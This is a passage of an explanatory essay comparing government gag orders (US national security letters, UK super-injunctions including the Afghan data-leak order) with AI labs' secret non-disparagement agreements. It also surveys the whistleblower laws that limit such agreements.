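The law changed while he waited. According to *In re National Security Letter* (Ikuta, 2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, the version Congress passed in 2006 required judges to accept the FBI's word that disclosure might do harm, unless the FBI had acted in bad faith. In 2008 another appeals court ruled in Merrill's case that the government needed a good reason to expect harm and could keep using the law only with extra safeguards. Congress rewrote the law in 2015.

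A senior FBI official must now certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or with diplomacy. If the recipient objects to the ban on disclosure, the government has 30 days to go to court and must give specific facts to justify the ban. The FBI must also reconsider it three years after the investigation began and again when the investigation closes.

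CREDO Mobile and Cloudflare argued that this still wasn't enough, because a company with millions of customers could admit to receiving one letter without alerting any particular suspect. Ikuta answered that the FBI had to consider each recipient separately, and could not properly impose a ban if admitting to the letter would do no harm. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law. It conceded that if the FBI keeps a ban in place when it closes an investigation, the bureau's procedures never require another review, but noted that a judge can order regular ones.

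Judges sometimes reject these bans. A lower court lifted the bans on two letters that CREDO received in 2013, because the FBI had not justified them well enough. But the process was slow, and much of it was secret. CREDO received its first letter in 2011. According to EFF, the digital rights group that represented both companies, CREDO could not reveal that it was one of the challengers until the government dropped an appeal in November 2016.

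Companies may also publish roughly how many of these orders they have received. A company can report a range such as 0 to 99 once a year, or a wider range twice a year. CREDO and Cloudflare complained that because the lowest range starts at zero, a company that has received one letter must falsely suggest that it may have received none. Readers who know the rule will not be misled much. Because a company that has never received a letter can say "none", one that reports "0 to 99" has probably received at least one.

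### Trafigura and the super-injunction

A super-injunction is an English court order that forbids people to publish certain information or to reveal that the order exists. Most people in Britain first heard of them in 2009 because of Trafigura, an oil trading company. A contractor had dumped waste in Ivory Coast from a ship that Trafigura had chartered, and The Guardian had obtained a report on the waste's possible effects, written for Trafigura's lawyers. In September Trafigura got an order that stopped the newspaper from publishing the report or mentioning the order.

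The next month an MP submitted a question in Parliament that referred to the order. The Guardian told its readers that it could not report a parliamentary question and could not say why. Within hours people online had identified the question, and the following day Trafigura's lawyers dropped their objection to the newspaper reporting it.

Hiding an order can have a practical purpose, because people who know that something is missing will look for it. That is a strong reason if finding it could get someone killed. Trafigura could say only that the report was preliminary and legally privileged, which may have justified keeping the report confidential but hardly justified hiding the order as well.

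After complaints about this case and one involving the footballer John Terry, a senior judge issued guidance in 2011. *MOD v Persons Unknown* (Chamberlain, 2025) summarises it as allowing super-injunctions only when strictly necessary, and normally just for long enough to notify the person they restrain. Without that secrecy, a blackmailer might hear about the order and publish the photographs before anyone could serve it on him. Longer secrecy requires "truly exceptional circumstances".

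### The leak that Britain hid for nearly two years

In early 2022 someone working for the British government accidentally released a spreadsheet containing 33,000 records on almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, according to ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case*. Many had worked with the British, and the government feared that the Taliban would kill them if it got the list.

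The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak in August 2023, when someone posted about it in a Facebook group. Two media organisations also found out and agreed not to publish, but the ministry wanted an order in place in case others heard. On 1 September a judge granted one that bound anyone in the world who knew of it. The ministry had asked for an ordinary injunction, but the judge decided that the order itself should also be secret.

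The case passed to Mr Justice Chamberlain, who kept the order in place that November but found the decision difficult. He considered telling the public that an order existed. However, a government lawyer had already said in open court, in a case about relocating Afghans, that an order in another case prevented her from disclosing something. Chamberlain thought hostile states might connect her statement with the announcement and work out what had happened.

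He also described the harm done by the secrecy. MPs were free to discuss the leak in Parliament, but they could not ask about it if they had never heard of it. Ministers were making decisions about whom to rescue in a "scrutiny vacuum", and he thought decisions open to scrutiny were likely to be better as well as more legitimate. He expected people to suspect, once they found out, that the government had used the courts for censorship.

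By May 2024 he had concluded that the order should end. His reasons are in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (Chamberlain, 2025), which he could not publish at the time. The ministry had first expected to need about four months. Eight months later it was planning to offer relocation to about 20,000 people, at a cost of several billion pounds, without any public debate. Another 80,000, counting relatives, would get at most a warning. They were deciding whether to marry or have children without knowing that their lives were under threat.

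Chamberlain would have lifted the secrecy about the order even if he had kept the ban on reporting the leak, so that people could at least debate whether governments should get such orders. The ministry put the chance that this would cause harm at 25–35%, and he no longer thought that was enough to justify the secrecy.

The Court of Appeal disagreed and restored the whole order that summer. Vos, Singh and Warby (2025), in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, reasoned that publicity would send the Taliban looking for the list long before any campaign in Parliament could help the people on it. They also thought that anyone who knew about the order could piece the leak together from scattered clues. They wrote that the length of time the secrecy had lasted was not a good reason to end it if it was still necessary.

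The government then asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant, to review its policy. According to the High Court's press summary *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), he found it unlikely that the Taliban would target people merely for being on the list. Chamberlain lifted the order on 15 July 2025, and the courts released their earlier judgments the same day.

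The judges may well have been right to be cautious in 2023, but they relied heavily on risk assessments from the ministry that wanted secrecy. Chamberlain left it to others to consider whether courts give such assessments too much weight. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee found that the order had made ordinary political accountability "largely impossible for nearly two years", according to UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*.

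### Comparing the orders with the labs' contracts

These two kinds of order suggest five safeguards for a secret that hides itself, though the Afghan order lacked one of them.

| Safeguard | National security letters | The Afghan order | OpenAI's and Anthropic's secret clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific harm from revealing the order itself | An FBI official must certify one of four kinds | The Taliban might work out that there had been a leak | Neither company has named one |
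| An independent decision-maker | A judge, if the recipient asks | Judges, from the start | Nobody reviewed the secrecy before people signed |
| A time limit or review | The FBI reviews the ban twice, and judges can order more reviews | Judges held repeated hearings, at first every few weeks | OpenAI's clause lasted "now and forever"; no review is known at Anthropic |
| Aggregate reporting | Companies may publish numbers in ranges | None | None |
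| Eventual publication | Recipients can publish much of the story once the FBI lifts the ban | The courts published the order and judgments | The terms came out through leaks, accusations and people who refused to sign or were later released |

OpenAI was less restrictive than the FBI in one respect, because it let signers tell their spouses, parents and children about the terms, while the FBI did not let Merrill tell his girlfriend.

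The case for keeping non-disparagement clauses secret is weakest on the question of harm. Suppose outsiders learn that Alice, the evaluator in the earlier example, has promised not to criticise her old lab. They can't work out from this how the lab trains its models or what its customers' data contains. They learn only that her silence is not evidence in the lab's favour. This may embarrass the lab, but it is true and puts nobody in danger.

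Some private agreements could pass this test. If a lab hires a researcher to help repair a serious security flaw, news that she has signed any agreement might tell attackers where to look. The lab could reasonably ask her to keep the agreement secret until the flaw is fixed, but it would not need her to promise never to criticise the lab. It could explain who would be hurt by disclosure and roughly when the danger would end.

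Aggregate reporting would have taken little effort and given outsiders much of the information they needed. In the earlier example, ten insiders leave a lab without criticising it, and an outsider who assumes they are all free to speak puts the chance of serious grounds for criticism at 0.6%. If the lab had reported, without naming anyone, that between 75% and 99% of its leavers sign a ban on criticising it, she would put that chance between 26% and 49%. She would learn less from a reported range of 0% to 49%, because her estimate could then be anywhere from 0.6% to about 9%, so a lab that wanted to be honest would have to choose narrow ranges.

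Google DeepMind's lifetime ban in Britain doesn't need safeguards of this kind because staff were apparently free to disclose it, though it may have other faults.

### Whether consent is enough

A lab could reply that the state needs all these safeguards because it imposes its orders on people who never agreed to them. Merrill was bound only because he ran an internet company. An employee can refuse to sign, and she won't go to prison if she breaks the agreement. The Afghan order also bound any newspaper that learned of it, while OpenAI's agreement did not bind Vox.

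This is a good argument for requiring less of a private contract. It would be absurd to make a judge approve every severance agreement, and outsiders' freedom to publish is one reason the labs' clauses became public. But how much an employee's consent excuses depends on how the company obtained it. Nanda, who had a lawyer and was offered new money, consented about as freely as employees ever do. OpenAI got signatures by putting vested equity at risk, so they are much weaker evidence that the people signing thought the bargain was fair.

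Even perfect consent from Alice would not settle what the lab owes Tom, a colleague who relies on her opinion of the lab. He didn't agree to anything, and the money she received does not compensate him for being misled.

In the Afghan case, too, the people who knew about the secret accepted it at first. The two media organisations had agreed not to publish, and neither opposed the order. Chamberlain still asked the Attorney General to appoint a barrister, because the order also affected people who did not know it existed. The barrister was to make the arguments that the ministry had not made, including about harm to those people. When a lab and a departing employee negotiate, the employee may have a lawyer, but nobody represents Tom or the engineer who is about to apply for a job at the lab.

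A lab can protect outsiders without involving a judge. It could publish its standard exit agreement, report each year roughly how many people signed one, and set a date on which any remaining secrecy ends. More simply, it could let signers say that they have promised not to criticise it, as Anthropic has committed to doing since October 2024. Then Tom could ask Alice, and the lab would need the other measures mainly for people who prefer not to answer. A small lab could combine several years into one figure, because if only one person left last year, reporting that one person signed would identify her.

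## The complaint to the US securities regulator, and the laws that limit such clauses

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all loosened their terms voluntarily, though mostly under public pressure. In July 2024 it emerged that whistleblowers had also sought US government action against OpenAI by filing a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

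The SEC, which protects investors, relies on insiders to tell it about fraud, so it has a rule against contracts between a company and its staff that hinder such reports.

### What the whistleblowers alleged

In the letter, the lawyers listed four faults in OpenAI's agreements:

1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
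3. Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves broke securities law.
4. Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The objection to confidentiality is the one most closely related to agreements that forbid their own disclosure. Someone who isn't allowed to show her contract to anyone will have trouble finding out whether it is legal, and more trouble reporting it if it isn't.

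Some of this seems to conflict with the general release that Vox obtained, which let signers give information to government agencies. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* nevertheless repeats the claim that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for the SEC. The whistleblowers may have meant other documents, since they also complained about employment contracts, and OpenAI changed its exit terms over the years. The complaint is not public, so outsiders can't check which clauses it quotes.

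The lawyers urged the SEC to "immediately approve an investigation into OpenAI's prior NDAs" and to review the company's efforts to fix them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). They also wanted OpenAI to hand over every contract that contained an NDA, tell past and present staff that they could report violations, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. The notice would have been useful even without the fines, because OpenAI's emails in May had missed some former staff.

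An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her statement was true but didn't address the allegation that the earlier agreements had been illegal.

The office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, had given reporters the lawyers' letter. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of the new ones. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how many requests it had received from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities. The last question was shrewd because any such requests would suggest that employees thought they needed permission, though a lack of requests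 might mean only that nobody with a complaint wanted to ask the company first.

When Business Insider asked the SEC about the complaint, a representative replied that the agency does not comment on the "existence or nonexistence" of a possible submission. This Glomar response is reasonable because confirming a complaint could help a company work out who made it. No penalty against OpenAI over its agreements is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that the SEC found nothing wrong, since it investigates in private and often closes cases without an announcement.

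### Why the rule protects a report and not an essay

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010. Someone whose information leads to penalties over $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By 2023 the SEC had awarded over $1 billion, including nearly $279 million in a single award, according to Mondaq's *SEC Fines Private Employer for Language in Employee Separation Agreements*.

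Rule 21F-17 supports the programme by forbidding anyone to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. It applies to private companies as well as publicly listed ones, because private companies also sell shares and can defraud the people who buy them.

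In September 2023, the SEC took action against Monolith Resources, a clean-technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees, over its separation agreements. Monolith had signed 22 of them with departing staff in about three years, according to the law firm Willkie. As quoted in JD Supra's *Implications of Two Recent SEC Enforcement Actions*, the agreements said that nothing in them limited signers' right to file a claim with any government agency. But signers also gave up any reward they might earn by doing so. The SEC treated this waiver as impeding them, presumably because people are less willing to risk reporting fraud if they can't be paid for it.

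Monolith paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found no case in which the company enforced the term or stopped anyone from talking to SEC staff, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2023). Benjamin Calitri, whose firm represents whistleblowers, notes in *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company* that the SEC had never before charged a private company outside the securities business under this rule.

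The case helps explain why the allegation about rewards could matter even if OpenAI had always let people report. It also weakens one of OpenAI's best public defences, that it had never taken anyone's equity, because a company can be liable under Rule 21F-17 for a term it never enforced.

OpenAI could easily have afforded a fine. Monolith paid about $10,200 per agreement. At that rate, 500 agreements would have cost OpenAI about $5 million, less than 0.01% of its $80 billion valuation in 2024. The SEC doesn't set penalties by simple multiplication, but OpenAI could have afforded a much larger one. Publication of its terms might have mattered more. The SEC quoted Monolith's terms in a public order, so anyone can now read them, including former employees who had wondered what they had signed.

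Suppose a researcher learns that her lab told investors its new model had passed a safety test that the model had failed. She can send the results to the SEC, and the lab may not use her NDA or non-disparagement agreement to stop her. If she publishes the same results in a magazine, the rule does not protect her, because it covers only communication with SEC staff.

This makes some sense, because SEC staff can examine a trade secret without passing it to the lab's competitors, whereas a magazine can't. But that is a reason to restrict the publication of confidential evidence, not to ban an essay that contains none. The rule also covers only possible securities violations. If the lab had told investors the truth about the failed test and released the model anyway, there might be no violation to report, however dangerous the model was.

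### What the labour board protects

In 2023, the National Labor Relations Board ruled against the Michigan hospital in *McLaren Macomb*, a decision that lets signers speak to a much larger audience. US labour law gives employees the right to act together over their pay and conditions. According to Kelley Drye, the Board held that this right covers speaking to a wide range of people, including journalists and the public on social media, unless the speech is too disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue to be protected.

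The decision covers workers whether or not they belong to a union, and an employer can break the law just by offering the agreement, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains. It doesn't cover supervisors, so Sutskever and Leike, who led a research team at OpenAI, would probably not have been protected. A more junior colleague could tell a newspaper that the lab punished staff who reported failed tests, because that concerns how the lab treats its employees. She would have a harder time claiming protection for an article saying the lab's models endangered the public, unless she could connect the danger to her colleagues' working conditions.

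The Board objected to the secrecy clause as well as the ban on criticism. It reasoned that secrecy could keep a signer from filing a charge, helping the Board investigate, or discussing the severance terms with colleagues. Kelley Drye describes the clause as hiding even the agreement's existence, although the clause mentioned only the terms. The Board's reasoning applies either way, because a worker who is forbidden to reveal the terms can't tell anyone that one of them is illegal.

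A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024, without deciding whether the Board was right to abandon its earlier, more lenient approach. In April 2026 the Board applied its decision in the hospital case to Prime Communications, a telecom retailer that barred departing staff from discussing their agreements and whose ban on criticism was meant to be "as broad as possible", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NLRB Reaffirms Limits on Severance Agreements* (2026). Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* says the Board did not reconsider that decision because it lacked the three votes it customarily requires to overrule a precedent.

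The Senate removed that obstacle in August by confirming a third Republican member. The Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, has already asked it to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case called Valley Radiology, according to Foley & Lardner. On 19 November, Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) still listed the decision among Carey's targets and reported no ruling against it. Carey can also decline to prosecute a case, and nobody can appeal her refusal. A lab employee with a good claim under the present rule could therefore find that nobody will bring it.

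A different decision may be more useful against agreements that forbid their own disclosure. Ralphs, a supermarket chain, required its workers to take disputes to private arbitration and to keep the "existence, content, and outcome" of any case confidential. On 10 August 2026 the Board ruled that the company could keep the content and outcome secret, because a federal statute protects the confidentiality of arbitration, but could not forbid workers to mention that a case had taken place. The Board called such a ban a "perpetual gag order", according to National Law Review's *NLRB Upholds Confidentiality Provision in Arbitration Agreement in Part*.

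The Board thus allowed Ralphs to keep a matter confidential but not to hide that the matter existed. The decision is about arbitration rather than severance, so it doesn't settle whether a lab may hide an exit agreement. But it suggests that an objection to concealment could survive if *McLaren Macomb* were overruled, since even a Board that tolerates broad confidentiality may object when an employer hides the existence of what is confidential.

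### California's two laws

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's rules cover many of their staff. Since 2022 the state has forbidden employers to use a separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else the person reasonably believes to be illegal. If a non-disparagement clause restricts what an employee may reveal about conditions at work, the agreement must also include a plain statement that the employee can still discuss unlawful acts.

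The law does not limit whom she can tell, so she could go to a newspaper. But employers can still protect trade secrets, obtain a general release, and keep the amount of a severance payment confidential. The law also does not seem to prohibit a promise not to call a lab's lawful strategy reckless.

California also requires employers to give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met this requirement, since seven days usually include five business days. The required period would have had to be longer to make much difference at OpenAI.

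SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI systems, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids their developers from making contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this, roughly, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can also report violations of SB 53.

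SB 53 is broader than most whistleblower laws because the danger reported need not be illegal, but it is narrow in other ways. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and doesn't expressly mention former employees. An engineer who works on making chips run faster and happens to see an alarming test result would not be covered. The law protects reports only to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

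Congress may also replace parts of SB 53. A draft federal law would, for three years, override state rules on how companies build AI models, and the office of one of its drafters said it would "federalize" California's frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the draft had been split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor. Whether SB 53's protections for employees would survive depends on the final wording.

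### A federal bill and the European rules

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would cover current and former employees of AI companies, and contractors. They could report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists members of Congress, the Justice Department and their own managers among those they could tell.

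The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an employee who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and sue if it failed to act. She could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights (congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The sponsors said they introduced the bill partly because AI companies' exit agreements and NDAs discourage people from going to the government (Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025)).

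The bill has wide support but has made little progress. Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it passes first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The lead Democratic sponsor, Chris Coons, could reintroduce the bill, but it would have to start over.

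Even with such a law, a dismissed employee would have to show why the company dismissed her. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with it and that it had fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and a court might also find it hard to decide.

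The European Union has a general whistleblower directive, and from 2 August 2026 its AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They can report to their employer or go directly to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for such reports in November 2025.

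The directive sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. No contract can waive its protections. But the disclosure must concern a breach of the rules or conduct that defeats their purpose, and national courts apply the directive through each member state's own law. A researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract probably could not rely on it.

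| Law | Whom it covers | To whom they may speak | Whether it reaches secrecy about the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone reporting a possible securities violation | SEC staff | Only towards the SEC |
| *McLaren Macomb* | US employees who are not supervisors | Colleagues, the Board, the press and the public, about working conditions | Yes, if the secrecy clause is too broad |
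| California's law on separation agreements | Departing and former employees | Anyone, about unlawful acts in the workplace | Only where secrecy would hide unlawful acts |
| SB 53 | Developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | The attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Only where secrecy would block such a report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Current and former employees, contractors | Congress, federal authorities, the employer | Only where secrecy would block such a report |
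| EU directive, with the AI Act | Workers past, present and prospective, contractors | The employer and authorities, and the public in some cases | Only where revealing it is necessary to report a breach |

Only the labour board's decision treats the secrecy of an exit agreement as wrong in itself, and it is the protection most likely to disappear soon. The other laws let a signer mention the agreement only to particular people or in particular kinds of report. None of these protections gives a former manager the right to tell a friend that she has promised not to criticise her old lab.

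### Whether OpenAI could have enforced its release

A clause that breaks no statute may still be unenforceable under contract law. Barnes had understood from legal advice that OpenAI's whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Several arguments support that view, but no court is known to have tested them.

One argument against enforcing the ban on criticism is that OpenAI gave nothing new in return for it, since the employee only kept equity units she had already earned. The argument's success depends on whether an arbitrator would read "general release" in the equity documents as including such a ban.

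An employee could also argue economic duress, meaning that OpenAI used a wrongful threat to leave her no reasonable choice. In 1984 a California appeals court applied this doctrine in a small excavation firm's case. A developer owed the firm about $72,000, knew the firm was close to ruin, and offered $50,000 if it gave up the rest. The firm signed under protest, and the court let it recover the balance.

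Someone whose former employer threatens her savings is clearly in a similar position, but there are also clear differences. The developer had no good reason to refuse payment, whereas OpenAI could point to documents that seemed to entitle it to cancel the units. Most OpenAI researchers could find another well-paid job and weren't facing bankruptcy. An arbitrator might decide that hiring a lawyer and contesting the threat was a reasonable alternative to signing, as it proved to be for Kokotajlo, who didn't sign and kept his units. Duress also makes a contract voidable rather than void, so an employee who signed, kept the equity for years and then objected might have waited too long.

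California courts will also refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable, which usually requires both unfair bargaining and unfair terms. The seven-day deadline and the unexpected ban on criticism inside a "general release" would help show unfair bargaining. The terms were one-sided, with no end date and no cap on damages. But signers confirmed that they had a lawyer or had chosen not to have one, and they were educated people with a lot of money at stake. A judge or arbitrator who found the ban unconscionable could also strike out only that clause, which would free the signer to speak but leave her other promises in place.

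Which state's law applies also matters. California limits what an employer can demand before it pays wages that are already due, and an employee might argue that vested equity counts as wages. But many holding companies use Delaware law, and Delaware courts generally hold business partners to the bargains they signed. In January 2024 the state's highest court enforced an agreement under which former partners of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald lost deferred payments if they went to work for a competitor. OpenAI could have argued that losing units for refusing to sign a release was no different. An employee could reply that she would lose her units for wanting to speak, not for competing as the partners had.

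The ban on criticism looks like the legally weakest part of OpenAI's agreement, and the release of legal claims looks like the strongest. But a former employee could hardly have learned this from earlier cases, because the agreement required private arbitration for most disputes.

### Whether people speak when the law lets them

If informal pressure silences people more than contracts do, as Barnes believes, narrowing the contracts might change little. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied the effect of narrowing such contracts in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. Around 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois each restricted the use of NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as sexual harassment. The economists compared what workers in those states wrote about their employers on Glassdoor, a website for anonymous reviews, before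 and after the laws, and used workers in other states to account for national trends.

The study found that employers' ratings fell once the laws took effect, and more reviews mentioned harassment. Firms are unlikely to have become worse places to work in three states at once, so the natural explanation is that some workers had been holding back. The reviews were anonymous, so if NDAs discouraged people from writing them, an NDA probably discourages someone even more from publishing an article under her own name.

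An average rating can also barely change even when a few new reviews contain useful information. Suppose an employer has 100 reviews averaging 3.5 stars out of five, and a change in the law leads five more people to post one-star reviews. The average falls only to about 3.4, but a job-seeker who reads the five reviews may learn about a manager she would want to avoid.

The study has limits as evidence about AI labs. Glassdoor's reviewers are self-selected. The laws also passed during the #MeToo movement, when people were becoming more willing to report harassment. Comparing states deals with this only if the movement did not affect the three states more than the rest. Publicity about the laws may also have encouraged people who had never signed an NDA to speak out. The laws concerned NDAs that hid illegal conduct, mostly in ordinary workplaces. A law that freed a few hundred AI researchers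 to criticise their employers' lawful decisions might have a larger effect, because the researchers know things of greater public importance, or a smaller one, because they depend on a handful of companies for jobs and access to models.

### Criticism that no statute protects

Suppose Alice managed a small team at a lab in San Francisco. When she left, the lab paid her money it didn't already owe her in return for a promise never to criticise it or reveal the agreement. She had a lawyer and a month to think. A year later, the lab announces that it will halve the testing time for its next model. The change is legal, and the lab has told its investors about it. Alice thinks it is reckless, and a newspaper invites her to say so.

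Alice has nothing to report to the SEC, and *McLaren Macomb* does not cover her because she is a manager. California's law on separation agreements protects her if she discloses unlawful acts, but there are none to disclose. SB 53 would not cover an opinion article even if it covered former staff. If the lab were in London, section 43J would probably not help either, because she has an opinion about public facts and no information to disclose. The contract-law arguments are also weak, because she got something new for her promise and had time to consider it.

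The Right to Warn letter had criticized much the same gap. Grassley's bill would help Alice if she wanted to tell Congress about a substantial and specific danger, but it would not let her write the article.

Legislators have fair reasons to hesitate before banning this bargain altogether. Alice was free to refuse it, and some dismissed employees would get a smaller payment, or none, if they couldn't offer their silence in return. But a law could void only the term that requires her to keep the bargain secret, so that she could at least tell the newspaper why she was turning it down.
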